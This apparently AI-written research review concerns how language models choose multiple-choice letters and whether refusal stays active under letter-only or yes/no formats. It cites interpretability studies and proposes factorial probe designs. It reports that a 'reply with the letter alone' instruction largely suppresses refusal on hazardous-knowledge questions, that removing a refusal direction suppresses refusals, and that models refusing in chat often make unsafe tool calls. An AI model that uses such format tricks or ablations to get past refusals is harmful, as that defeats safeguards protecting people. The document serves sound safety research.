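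The first two columns of figures are good evidence that the correctness score affects the answer, but weak evidence for Wong and colleagues' conclusion that the score is coupled to the symbol. A simpler explanation is that the score means only "this option is right", with no letter in it. Such a score would produce the same pattern, apart from the −0.28. "White" is the right answer in both prompts, so copying its score from white to white should change almost nothing, wherever the model stores the letter. Matching by letter gives grey the high score and white the low one, and the model then tends to output grey's letter.

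The columns for the whole vector are harder to interpret. With the texts swapped, matching by text worked better in the Llama model and matching by letter in the Qwen model, so the two models probably store different information alongside the score.

The model may not commit to a winner as soon as the list ends. When Wong and colleagues copied the components used by the second classifier, they found almost no effect at the end of the list or at the word "Answer", but they did find one at the final bracket, just before the letter. So the winner is readable at the end of the list, but that signal does not control the answer by itself. Later layers may collect the scores of the separate options. The order of the two stages is well supported in these two small models and this prompt format, but it is less clear when the model combines the scores into a single choice.

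### The dispute over a "correct answer feature"

A signal that marks the right option, wherever it appears in the list, is often called a correct answer feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The feature was active on 1945, and attention heads at the end of the prompt used it to find that option and retrieve its letter. To test this, they suppressed the feature on 1945, added it to one of the wrong years and tracked how the model's answer changed.

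There is a strong argument that such a feature cannot explain every answer. In a language model, the state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. If a prompt lists the options before the question, nothing stored on an option can mark it as correct, because the question has not yet appeared. The same problem arises when options have to be compared. If a prompt asks which of two cities is further north and lists Oslo before Tromsø, the state at "Oslo" cannot encode whether Oslo is right, because Tromsø has not yet appeared. A model that answers such questions reliably must use some other method.

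The argument refutes the claim that the feature is the only mechanism. It does not show that models ignore the feature when the question comes first, as it did in both Wong's and Kamath's experiments. With that order, changing the signal changed the answer in three models. A model may well use the feature when it is available and another method when it is not.

If the same attention heads contributed most to the letter in both orders, that would be only weak evidence of a single mechanism that does not depend on the feature. The heads with the largest direct effect on the letter mostly act at the end of the process. Lieberum and colleagues traced this last stage in the 80-layer Chinchilla model. A head in layer 24 moved information from the text of the right option to the last position, and later heads, the strongest of them in layer 40, used that information to find the matching letter and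 copy it to the output. These later heads could find and copy the letter in the same way however the model had chosen the option.

Preliminary research notes in *Circuits Updates* suggest that the feature can also be intact when the answer is wrong. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) put a statement of harmful intent before each of 129 two-option questions. The feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, but accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1% because a refusal feature interfered with the heads that select the answer.

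The left-to-right constraint also applies to a refusal probe. If the prompt quotes a request and then asks "Will you help with this? Answer Yes or No.", the states on the words of the request cannot hold an answer to that question. They may encode that the request is harmful, or hold a tendency to refuse that the request itself triggers. A researcher who wants to find where the model turns refusal into "No" has to measure the states after the question.

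### What the place of measurement decides

Two researchers could study the same model on the same prompt and describe it differently, depending on where they measured. They would find the position of the chosen option in the middle layers at the end of the option list, and its letter in the late layers at the final bracket. Methods that rank neurons by their effect on the answer word usually measure at the final bracket, where the reply begins and the letter is most prominent.

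The late neurons at that position are therefore the most likely to belong to the response-token circuit. Neurons in the middle layers are better candidates for the decision, even at the same position, because in Olmo information about the right option's position seems to arrive there five layers before information about the token. The boundary differs between models, so a researcher would have to find it for each one.

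Scoring a component only by its direct effect on the answer adds to the bias towards symbols. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the output of the head in layer 24 of Chinchilla and let the rest of the model respond, the effect on the answer was exceptionally large. Most of that effect passed through the later heads that copy the letter, so a direct score would miss most of it.

It is less certain how many neurons, as opposed to attention heads, help choose a letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, the Olmo model's feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all the answer letters by about the same amount, and the differences between the scores came from the attention blocks. In Chinchilla, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Of these, 32 were attention heads and 13 were feed-forward blocks, most of which strongly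 favoured one or two particular letters.

The models differ in size and training, which may explain the disagreement. Both studies also measured whole blocks. Neurons inside a block can cancel each other out, so a block with no net preference may still contain some neurons that strongly favour "A" and others that strongly favour "B". Neither study counted such neurons. If attention mostly determines the word, a neuron ranking covers only part of the path, and the top-ranked neurons may amplify a preference that attention heads have already produced.

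### How "Yes" and "No" differ from letters

No published study appears to have applied Wong and colleagues' shuffling test to yes-or-no answers, let alone to answers about refusal. The two-stage account is therefore established only for letters, and there are reasons to expect yes-or-no answers to differ.

A letter gets its meaning from the list in the prompt. "B" can stand for 1945 in one question and grey in the next, so the model has to look up the connection each time. "No" means much the same in most contexts, so a state that represents a negative answer could already point towards the word "No" without a late lookup. The two stages would then overlap, making it harder to find a layer where the decision is present but the word is absent. A yes-or-no question also has no list of options, so a classifier can't detect a list position instead of the word.

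The closest study of a yes-or-no answer is another experiment by Kamath and colleagues. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no, then gave it "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", or "No" when they replaced yellow with red. One group of attention heads responded when the colour fitted the object, and activated a feature for plausible properties, which led through a correct-answer feature to "Yes". Another group responded when the colour did not fit, and activated a feature for discordant statements, which led through a feature for false statements to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model worked out the colour of a banana and compared it with the one stated, as they had expected it to.

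The judgement came before the word here too. When the researchers changed the input to these heads by suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to play similar roles for "18+5=23?". But Kamath and colleagues always used "No" for a false statement. They did not test the reverse, with "No" for a true statement, so their results cannot show whether the features for falsehood would then lead to "Yes" or still favour "No".

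Changing "No" to "Yes" through the first group of heads also took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the second. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model may answer "No" after a single sign of a mismatch, but "Yes" only if several checks succeed. A logit gap hides this kind of difference because it puts both words on one scale.

It is also unclear whether refusals use this route. "Will you help with this?" is not a question about whether an object has a property. If the model computes "No" to a false statement and "No" to a harmful request separately until near the output, a control question such as "Is Paris in Italy?" will identify the neurons they share there, but miss neurons for saying that one cannot or will not do something. A harmless question about the model's own abilities, such as "Can you see my screen?", would be a useful second control.

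*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) studied yes-or-no decisions in reasoning tasks and identified attention heads that attend to the negative answer word in the instruction, whatever the question. Fine-tuning these heads reduced the models' bias towards negative answers. This is direct evidence that some components are tied to the answer word in a yes-or-no format, and it suggests that the phrase "Answer Yes or No" works partly like a short list of options from which the model copies. The components are attention heads, though, and the study does not concern refusal.

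Research on negation supports the point that late layers can depart from what earlier layers computed. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of sentence beginnings, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same words without "not". The models preferred the right ending in 91.8 to 96.5% of the plain sentences but in only 45.2 to 57.6% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the logit gap in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. Middle layers built a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promoted words for solids and liquids. Attention in later layers then pushed the answer back towards words associated with "gas".

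When Zhou and colleagues prevented the later attention blocks from bringing in information from other positions, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9% in Mistral. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because they come from the best starting layer for each model. The experiment tests how models understand "not" in a sentence rather than how they answer "No". It is still relevant to designing a refusal probe, because a researcher who reverses the answer code by asking "Will you not help with this?" adds a step that models of this kind often get wrong.

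## Whether refusal is active when only one word is allowed

Ranking neurons can identify the circuit that produces refusal only if that circuit is active during the measurement. Late layers may turn a decision to refuse into "No", much as they turn a chosen option into its letter in a multiple-choice question. But an instruction to answer in one word could keep the model from reaching that decision. The "No" would then come from something else, such as a judgement that the request is harmful, and no scoring method could find refusal neurons with that prompt.

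Small changes in format can weaken refusal. Chat models are trained with a few formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out without rewording the requests, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

Multiple-choice versions of safety tests also give different scores from open-ended ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the two formats on five models, including GPT-5.2. On BBQ, a test of social bias, 94.3% of multiple-choice answers were safe, compared with 99.2% of open-ended answers. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because multiple-choice answers were checked against a fixed key while a language model judged the open-ended ones. These scores aren't enough to tell whether the format changed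 what happened inside the model or only what it could express.

### The same hazardous questions with and without options

Epifantsev and colleagues examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the open-ended version, they removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. Llama answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice version, they took the most likely next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

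Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in 1.3%, so the comparison depends on a small group of questions. For Llama, these are the questions it refused in at least six of ten runs. When given options and told to reply with only the letter, the models refused almost none of these questions and answered them correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

The accuracy result is the more informative of the two. If refusal were active but the model had no permitted word to express it, its answers might be less accurate, and they were not. However, the comparison is between different questions, and those the model tends to refuse may be easier for it, which would hide a moderate loss of accuracy.

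The researchers followed the answer through the layers with a tuned lens, which uses a small trained map at each layer to predict the model's final output from the intermediate state. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply within about four layers. The probability of "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's free-text refusals, stayed near zero throughout, even for questions the model usually refused in free text. In the open-ended format, the probability of a refusal opening rose gradually, and it rose further for questions the model refused more often.

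| What the researchers tracked | Layers in Llama-3.1-8B | Layers in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at its clearest | 11 | 16 |
| Refusal opening gains probability (open-ended) | 11–25 | 16–35 |
| Correct letter gains probability (multiple choice) | 15–18 | 22–25 |

The flat line for "I" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format. The multiple-choice lens was trained on prompts where the final output is nearly always a letter, so it maps intermediate states to letters. If the model's state at layer 12 favoured refusal and later layers reversed this, the lens would probably not show it. Reading the multiple-choice states through the open-ended lens would be a useful check, although that lens was not trained on those states.

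### Comparing formats with the refusal direction

The refusal direction provides a measure that does not depend on the lens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced it as something a researcher can remove from a model's states to suppress refusal, or add to them to make the model refuse harmless requests. Epifantsev and colleagues computed it from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts for safety research, and then measured how closely the state $h$ on each WMDP question aligned with the direction $r$:

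$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}$$

In layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model usually refused in free text had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and 0.035 to 0.038 when presented with options. Harmless prompts had a cosine of about 0.03, and a set of plainly harmful prompts had one of about 0.34.

The paper's abstract describes the multiple-choice states as roughly three times further from the refusal direction than the open-ended ones, which is misleading because the states in both formats are between 83 and 88 degrees from it. Their positions on the scale from the harmless to the harmful reference are more useful. The open-ended questions are 26 to 29% of the way along that scale and the multiple-choice questions about 2%. Almost all of the signal disappears when the format changes to multiple choice, but it was fairly weak even on open-ended questions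 that the model usually refused.

A low cosine can have several causes besides inactive refusal. The formula divides by the length of the state, so adding content unrelated to refusal, as a list of options does, lowers the result. But this would explain the whole drop only if the states were about three times as long in the multiple-choice format, which seems unlikely within a single layer.

More seriously, the direction may partly represent the opening words of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* converted a refusal direction directly into token scores, and the top words for a Llama model were "I", "Given" and "As". A state that leads to "B" might therefore have a low cosine with the direction simply because it does not lead to "I".

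The choice of dataset matters less. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, so a direction computed from BeaverTails may fit questions about weapons poorly. But refusals on safety grounds grouped together in that study, and Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions for different kinds of harm were very similar. A poor fit could explain why even the refused questions had a cosine of only 0.11. It is less likely to explain the gap between formats, because the researchers measured the same questions against the same direction in both formats.

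The layer numbers are a problem for Epifantsev and colleagues' argument that a fast process for choosing a letter pre-empts the slower build-up of refusal. The refusal signal is already weak in layer 11, and the letter does not gain probability until layers 15 to 18. A language model processes the prompt in one pass from first layer to last, so nothing in layer 15 can affect a state in layer 11. Whatever weakens the signal must act earlier, perhaps when the model processes the instruction or the options.

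The researchers also removed the refusal direction from the multiple-choice states, and the letter probabilities barely changed. They take this as a sign that the direction carries a safety signal and no information about the answer. They may be right, but the states were already close to the harmless level, so there was little to remove. Adding the direction would better test whether refusal can still affect a letter. For Qwen3-8B, the differences between formats were small and noisy, with cosines near zero and only 67 refused questions. The researchers call that result suggestive.

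Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setting where the model could call software tools, for example to make a bank transfer. Under standard prompting, 10 to 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The researchers also measured the component of each state along the refusal direction, without dividing by the state's length. This value was lower in the tool setting for four of the five models. In random pairs of one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the lower value 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

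They then reset this value in the tool runs to its level in the matching chat runs. This prevented 13 to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but less than half in most models. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no tool call rather than a safer one. The weaker signal therefore partly explains why refusal fails to carry over, but in most models it is not the main reason.

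In the same study, removing the direction made refusals rarer in three of the models but more common in Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. A low value along the direction can hardly mean that refusal is off in those two models. Anyone who uses the direction to compare formats should first check that it controls refusal in the model they are testing. Epifantsev and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the direction made refusals rarer and adding it made them more common.

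### The demand for a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues separated two of the differences between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, using 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in free text but answered correctly in multiple choice. One was a role sentence telling the model that it was looking at a multiple-choice question, and the other was a format instruction telling it to reply with the letter alone. All the prompts included the options.

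With only the role sentence, the probability of "I" stayed between about 0.34 and 0.52. The format instruction cut it from about 0.5 to 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The results were the same whether the instruction came in the user's message or in the system prompt, the developer's text that precedes the conversation, and similar across three different wordings. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the reduction in refusal in this model, and the options themselves for little of it.

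This is the most relevant result for a yes-or-no probe, which contains the same kind of instruction. But the measure is partly circular. The instruction limits the model to A, B, C or D, and the researchers then measure the probability of "I". A model that follows instructions well will give "I" a low probability whether or not it has internally decided to refuse. The drop from 0.5 to 0.05 could therefore mean either that no refusal forms or that one forms but the model has no permitted word to express it. An extra option such as "E) I would rather not answer" would help, because the model could then refuse without breaking the format.

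The causal test has a related problem. The researchers scored each attention head by how much it directly raised the combined logits of A, B, C and D, then set the outputs of the top ten heads to zero or to an average value. On questions that Llama usually refused in free text, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect.

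This effect is modest, since a probability of 0.05 is about a tenth of the level without the format instruction. The researchers describe the same level as a collapse of refusal in the instruction experiment, but here they count it as refusal re-emerging. The prompts may have differed enough to explain the different starting points, but it is hard to conclude much from a recovery that ends at 0.05.

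The rise may not involve refusal. The ten heads push towards letters in general, so removing them lowers the scores of all four letters. Since the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, other words, including "I", would gain even if the heads had no connection to refusal. The random heads do not rule this out, because they contributed little to the letters. A better control would be to track "The", the most common opening of Llama's non-refusing answers. If "The" rose by the same factor as "I", the ten heads would only be enforcing the format.

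The heads, in layers 24 to 31, also come too late to explain the missing refusal signal. They act long after the letter has gained its probability, and even longer after layer 11. At most they compete with a refusal word for the output. In Qwen3-8B, the letter remained after its heads were removed and the refusal word did not return. Epifantsev and colleagues report the same result under the system prompt that demands a letter. The experiment is reasonable evidence that late heads hold a letter in place in one small model under some prompts, but weak evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal.

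### When refusal changes the letter

A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Goel and colleagues suggests that refusal can be active when a model answers a multiple-choice question, and can affect which answer it picks. The model's accuracy on their 129 questions fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose, an effect they call harm pressure.

An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would produce. If the model reliably identified the right option and then chose the other one, accuracy would be close to zero. The stated purpose therefore seems to disrupt the model's choice rather than reverse it.

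The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which option the model represents as correct, but in most cases the correct answer feature was still stronger on the right option. The second was that attention heads still select the right option and a later step flips the letter. In that case the heads should attend mainly to the right option, but under harm pressure they often attended more to the wrong one. That left the third explanation, that something interferes with the heads themselves.

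To find the source of the interference, Goel and colleagues used a method that Kamath and colleagues had developed for explaining attention. A head compares the state at the current position, the query, with the state at each earlier position, the key. The higher the score of a pair, the more the head copies from that earlier position. If a sparse autoencoder describes both states as sums of features, the score also becomes a sum, apart from constant and error terms:

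$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\bigl(f_i^{\top} W g_j\bigr)$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two states, $W$ is fixed by the head's weights, $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the directions of the features, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their strengths. Each pair of features raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. A researcher can rank the pairs by the size of their effect and see why a head attends where it does.

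In ordinary questions, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer combines with the correct answer feature and raises the score of the right option. Under harm pressure this pair was still active, but a second pair opposed it. The researchers call the second pair's query feature "refuse and redirect". In a broad collection of texts, it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Here it combined with features that detect harmful phrases and lowered the head's attention to those phrases. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with the correct answer feature.

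Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. Harm detection was harder to control. Suppressing the main harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so switching off one is not enough.

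These notes are preliminary and cover only one model. The base model, which hasn't had the training that turns it into an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly with the harmful statements in place. This is consistent with the effect being due to refusal, which models mostly learn in that later training. Goel and colleagues also found that the feature interacted negatively with one for lists of medical symptoms, a topic on which the model tends to refer users to a doctor.

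It is less clear whether other models choose their answers in a way that would allow the same interference. The LessWrong essay *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports that three Llama 3 models relied on nearly the same heads whether the question came before or after the options, which suggests they may not depend mainly on a correct answer feature. This does not refute the harm pressure account, because the interference acts through harm features and does not need a correct answer feature, but nobody appears to have looked for the interference in Llama.

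The two studies seem to disagree. In Claude 3.5 Haiku a refusal feature was active and ruined the answers, while Llama and Qwen answered hazardous questions as accurately as other questions. The most likely reason is that the Claude prompts triggered refusal more strongly, since every one of them explicitly stated a harmful intent. A WMDP question sounds like an exam question and mentions no purpose, and even in free text it aligned much less with the refusal direction than plainly harmful prompts did. The models also differ, and Claude may have been trained to withhold information in other ways besides saying "I can't". Running the 129 questions on Llama-3.1-8B, with and without the statements of intent, would separate these explanations.

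### Predictions for a yes-or-no question about refusing

Neither study asked a model "Will you help with this? Answer Yes or No." Unlike a WMDP item, this question has a permitted answer that expresses refusal, so a model can decline and still follow the format.

If letters suppress refusal only because they can't express it, the suppression should largely disappear in a yes-or-no probe. The refusal direction should then be about as active as in free text, and removing it should make "No" less likely. If instead any demand for a bare answer prevents refusal, the direction should stay near its level for harmless prompts. The model could still answer "No", because it can recognise harm or predict how it would behave without being in a state that leads to refusal. Removing the direction would then leave the answer unchanged, and the top-ranked neurons would be those involved in making that judgement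 and producing the word "No".

The behaviour of models fits both possibilities. Gondil found that models are good at predicting their own refusals, even in borderline cases. He used three wordings of each request, and a borderline request was typically one that the model refused in one or two of the three. A model that gave the same prediction for all three wordings could therefore be right at most two times in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in about 78% of these cases, so its predictions must have changed with the wording, often in the same direction as its behaviour, though the figure comes from fewer than 40 requests. The prediction and the refusal may share part of their mechanism, or they may be separate processes that both respond to how harmful a wording sounds.

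The harm-pressure study, by contrast, suggests that if a feature such as "refuse and redirect" is active when the model answers, suppressing it should make "No" less likely on harmful requests. The mechanism is uncertain. In the multiple-choice questions, the feature favoured neither letter and lowered attention to harmful phrases, but a yes-or-no question has no list of answers with harmful content to choose from. If the feature only disrupted the choice between "Yes" and "No", the answers to harmful requests would be close to random. Gondil's results are evidence against that, because at least 95.8% of the models' predictions were right on requests they refused consistently, although he asked whether they would refuse rather than whether they would help.

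A researcher can check which case applies before ranking any neurons. They can compute the refusal direction from free-text replies, then measure it on the same requests in the yes-or-no format, with harmless requests in that format for comparison. If the value is low, they can reset it to its free-text level, as Gupta and colleagues did for tool calls, and see whether "No" becomes more likely. Even if it clearly does, the direction might be promoting negative words rather than refusal. To rule that out, the researcher has to ask a question to which a refusing model should answer "Yes".

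## Reversing the labels to separate refusal from the answer word

A model that will not help with a request should answer "No" to "Will you help with this?" and "Yes" to "Will you decline this?" Asking both questions about the same requests therefore separates refusal from the word "No". Using both harmful and harmless requests gives a factorial design with four combinations of decision and answer word: refuse/No, refuse/Yes, comply/No and comply/Yes. The researcher records every neuron's activation at the position where the answer begins and averages it within each combination.

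### Two effects and their interaction

Let $a_{RN}$ be a neuron's average activation when the model refuses and answers "No". The other three averages follow the same pattern, with $C$ for comply and $Y$ for "Yes". The behaviour effect $B$ is the difference between refusing and complying, averaged over both answer words. The token effect $T$ is the difference between "No" and "Yes", averaged over both decisions:

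$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{RN}+a_{RY})-(a_{CN}+a_{CY})\bigr], \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{RN}+a_{CN})-(a_{RY}+a_{CY})\bigr]$$

The interaction $I$ measures whether the answer word makes more difference when the model refuses than when it complies:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{RN}-a_{RY})-(a_{CN}-a_{CY})\bigr]$$

An ordinary probe asks only "Will you help with this?", so it compares refuse/No with comply/Yes. The interaction cancels, and the difference is the sum of the other two effects:

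$$a_{RN}-a_{CY} = B+T$$

Asking only "Will you decline this?" gives $a_{RY}-a_{CN} = B-T$. Both wordings are needed to isolate the behaviour effect. Half the sum of the two differences is $B$, and half the gap between them is $T$.

Two invented neurons show how much this can matter.

| Invented neuron | Refuse/No | Refuse/Yes | Comply/No | Comply/Yes | Behaviour effect | Token effect | Difference under "Will you help?" |
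|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Q | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Neuron P is active before "No" whether or not the model is refusing, and Q is active when the model refuses under either wording of the question. The ordinary probe gives a difference of 1.9 for P and 1.4 for Q, so it ranks the wrong neuron first. With "Will you decline?", the differences are −1.7 and 1.2, so P still ranks first by absolute size. Q ranks first only when the researcher combines the two wordings. The calculation has to use activations, because a score that includes the coupling to the answer words changes sign when the labels are reversed.

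The researcher also has to sort the prompts by what the model did, which may not be what the researcher expected. A model may refuse a request that looks harmless, or answer "No" to both questions about the same request. Free-text replies to the same requests provide a separate record of whether the model refuses. Requests with contradictory answers are best left out.

### Arbitrary codes and unrelated questions

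P's token effect could come from the word "No" or from negative answers in general, and the four combinations cannot distinguish these. To tell them apart, the researcher can use arbitrary letters as the answers and repeat the test with the letters' meanings swapped.

| Question about the request | Answer code | Answer if the model refuses | Answer if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you help with this? | Yes or No | No | Yes |
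| Will you decline this? | Yes or No | Yes | No |
| Will you help with this? | X means yes, Y means no | Y | X |
| Will you help with this? | Y means yes, X means no | X | Y |
| Will you decline this? | X means yes, Y means no | X | Y |
| Will you decline this? | Y means yes, X means no | Y | X |

Both letter codes need to be used with both questions. With "Will you help?" alone, switching the codes rules out neurons for a particular letter, but every refusal is still a negative answer, so a neuron for negative answers in general would look like a refusal neuron. Using both questions gives eight combinations, in which half of the refusals are negative answers, half are the letter X, and half of the negative answers are the letter X. The researcher can then estimate separate effects for refusal, negative answers and the letter. If P's activation follows negative answers here too, P represents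 denial. If negative answers have no consistent effect on it, P was probably tied to the word "No".

Unrelated questions such as "Is Paris in Italy?" are still useful alongside this design because they test whether the token effect extends beyond requests. A neuron that is active before "No" only when the question is about the model's own conduct would have a large token effect in the main design but none on the unrelated questions.

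### Correctness crossed with the model's own judgement

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) appears to be the fullest application of a factorial design to this kind of problem, though it concerns correct answers instead of refusals. Researchers can often predict from a model's residual stream whether its answer is right. Some take the predictor for a detector of truth, but it may track the model's judgement of its own answer, because models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones when asked. A refusal probe may track the word "No" in the same way.

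Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and on questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu drew one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct, "Yes" or "No". A pair stayed in the sample only if the model gave one word a probability of at least 0.7 for both answers.

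This gives four groups of answers. In two of them, the model's judgement conflicts with the answer's correctness, because the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one. Lu had between 249 and 2,146 of these conflict cases, depending on the model and topic. The residual-stream vectors came from the last token of the answer, before the question about belief appeared, so they cannot contain the "Yes" or "No" that the model went on to give.

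Lu computed a correctness direction and a judgement direction from the group averages. These are the vector counterparts of the behaviour effect and the token effect above. The usual contrast, which subtracts the wrong-and-rejected average from the right-and-endorsed average, equals their sum. On the conflict cases, a direction for correctness should score right-but-rejected answers higher than wrong-but-endorsed ones, and a direction for judgement should do the opposite.

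Lu fitted the directions on one topic, tested them on the other topic's conflict cases, and averaged the results over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the direction puts a randomly chosen pair of conflict cases in the expected order, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Judgement direction | Correctness direction |
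|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths, films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths, films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films, maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction works on the new topic every time, while the correctness direction always does worse than guessing. The change of topic is not the main reason, because the correctness direction also scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases when Lu tested it on unseen questions from the same topic. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on maths, at 0.693.

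A direction with no information about correctness would score about 0.5, so a result of 0.2 needs another explanation. The algebra suggests one. Call the correctness direction $d_C$ and the judgement direction $d_J$. The average vector for right-but-rejected answers minus the average for wrong-but-endorsed answers is $d_C - d_J$, so the gap between the two groups along the correctness direction is

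$$d_C\cdot(d_C-d_J) = \|d_C\|^2 - d_C\cdot d_J$$

If the two directions point partly the same way and the judgement direction is long enough, the gap is negative and the correctness direction ranks the conflict cases backwards, even though it contains information about correctness. An analysis of all four groups supports this. After Lu removed differences between questions, scores along the transferred correctness direction rose with correctness in all eight tests (coefficients of 0.098 to 0.226), but rose more with judgement (0.347 to 0.685).

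A factorial design therefore does not guarantee that the resulting direction is specific to the factor it is named after. Single neurons do not have this problem in the same form, because each neuron's behaviour effect and token effect are two separate numbers. The problem returns if a researcher adds up many neurons to make a refusal detector.

Lu also fitted a direction in the ordinary way, by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the judgements. This direction still ranked wrong-but-endorsed answers above right-but-rejected ones in all eight transfers, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874. This is the most useful result for refusal research, because it shows that a researcher who labels the data only by the behaviour of interest can still get a probe that follows something else when the two disagree, and will not notice if the test data contain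 few disagreements.

The comparison with Lu's study has limits. Lu observed the models' judgements and could not assign them, which left some groups small. In maths, Qwen2.5-7B produced 1,719 wrong-but-endorsed answers but only 168 right-but-rejected ones. Refusal researchers choose the question, so they can ask for "Yes" and "No" equally often. Questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong are not typical, and Lu makes no claim about how common the conflicts are in ordinary use. Lu also studied directions rather than neurons, and did not test whether intervening on those directions changed the answers.

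### Two controls for the answer letter

Lu also applied the directions, without refitting them, to 400 four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and 790 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Lu inserted each option's letter in turn as the model's answer and asked the model whether that answer was correct. For each of the 16 combinations of four models, two source topics and two target question sets, Lu reports the judgement direction's AUC minus the correctness direction's AUC.

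The letter itself could affect the result, for instance if a model tends to endorse "A". Lu used a regression to remove the part of each score that the letter and its probability could predict. The difference between the AUCs stayed clearly positive in 15 of the 16 comparisons, ranging from 0.142 to 0.627. In the other comparison, OLMo-3-7B with directions from the film questions, it fell from 0.193 to −0.030, with an interval of −0.138 to 0.077, so the letter and its probability may account for the whole effect there.

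The other control reverses the answer code. Lu asked each model to reply with X if the answer was correct and Y if it was incorrect, then asked again with the letters swapped. Suppose the model leans towards X by some amount $b$ whatever it is judging, and let $s$ be the strength of its judgement that the answer is correct. The two codes then give

$$z_{XY} = s+b, \qquad z_{YX} = s-b$$

and their average is $s$. The two versions agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.917 to 0.975, and where both were confident they gave the same verdict on 92.7 to 100% of options. With these new judgements the difference between the AUCs was positive in all 16 comparisons, at 0.176 to 0.682, and the interval excluded zero in 12.

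The four uncertain comparisons all use MMLU, where Llama-3.1-8B had only 13 right-but-rejected options and OLMo-3-7B had four. Lu reports that all 16 intervals lie above zero after a further adjustment for the answer's probability and length, but OLMo-3-7B's MMLU results deserve little weight because they depend on so few options.

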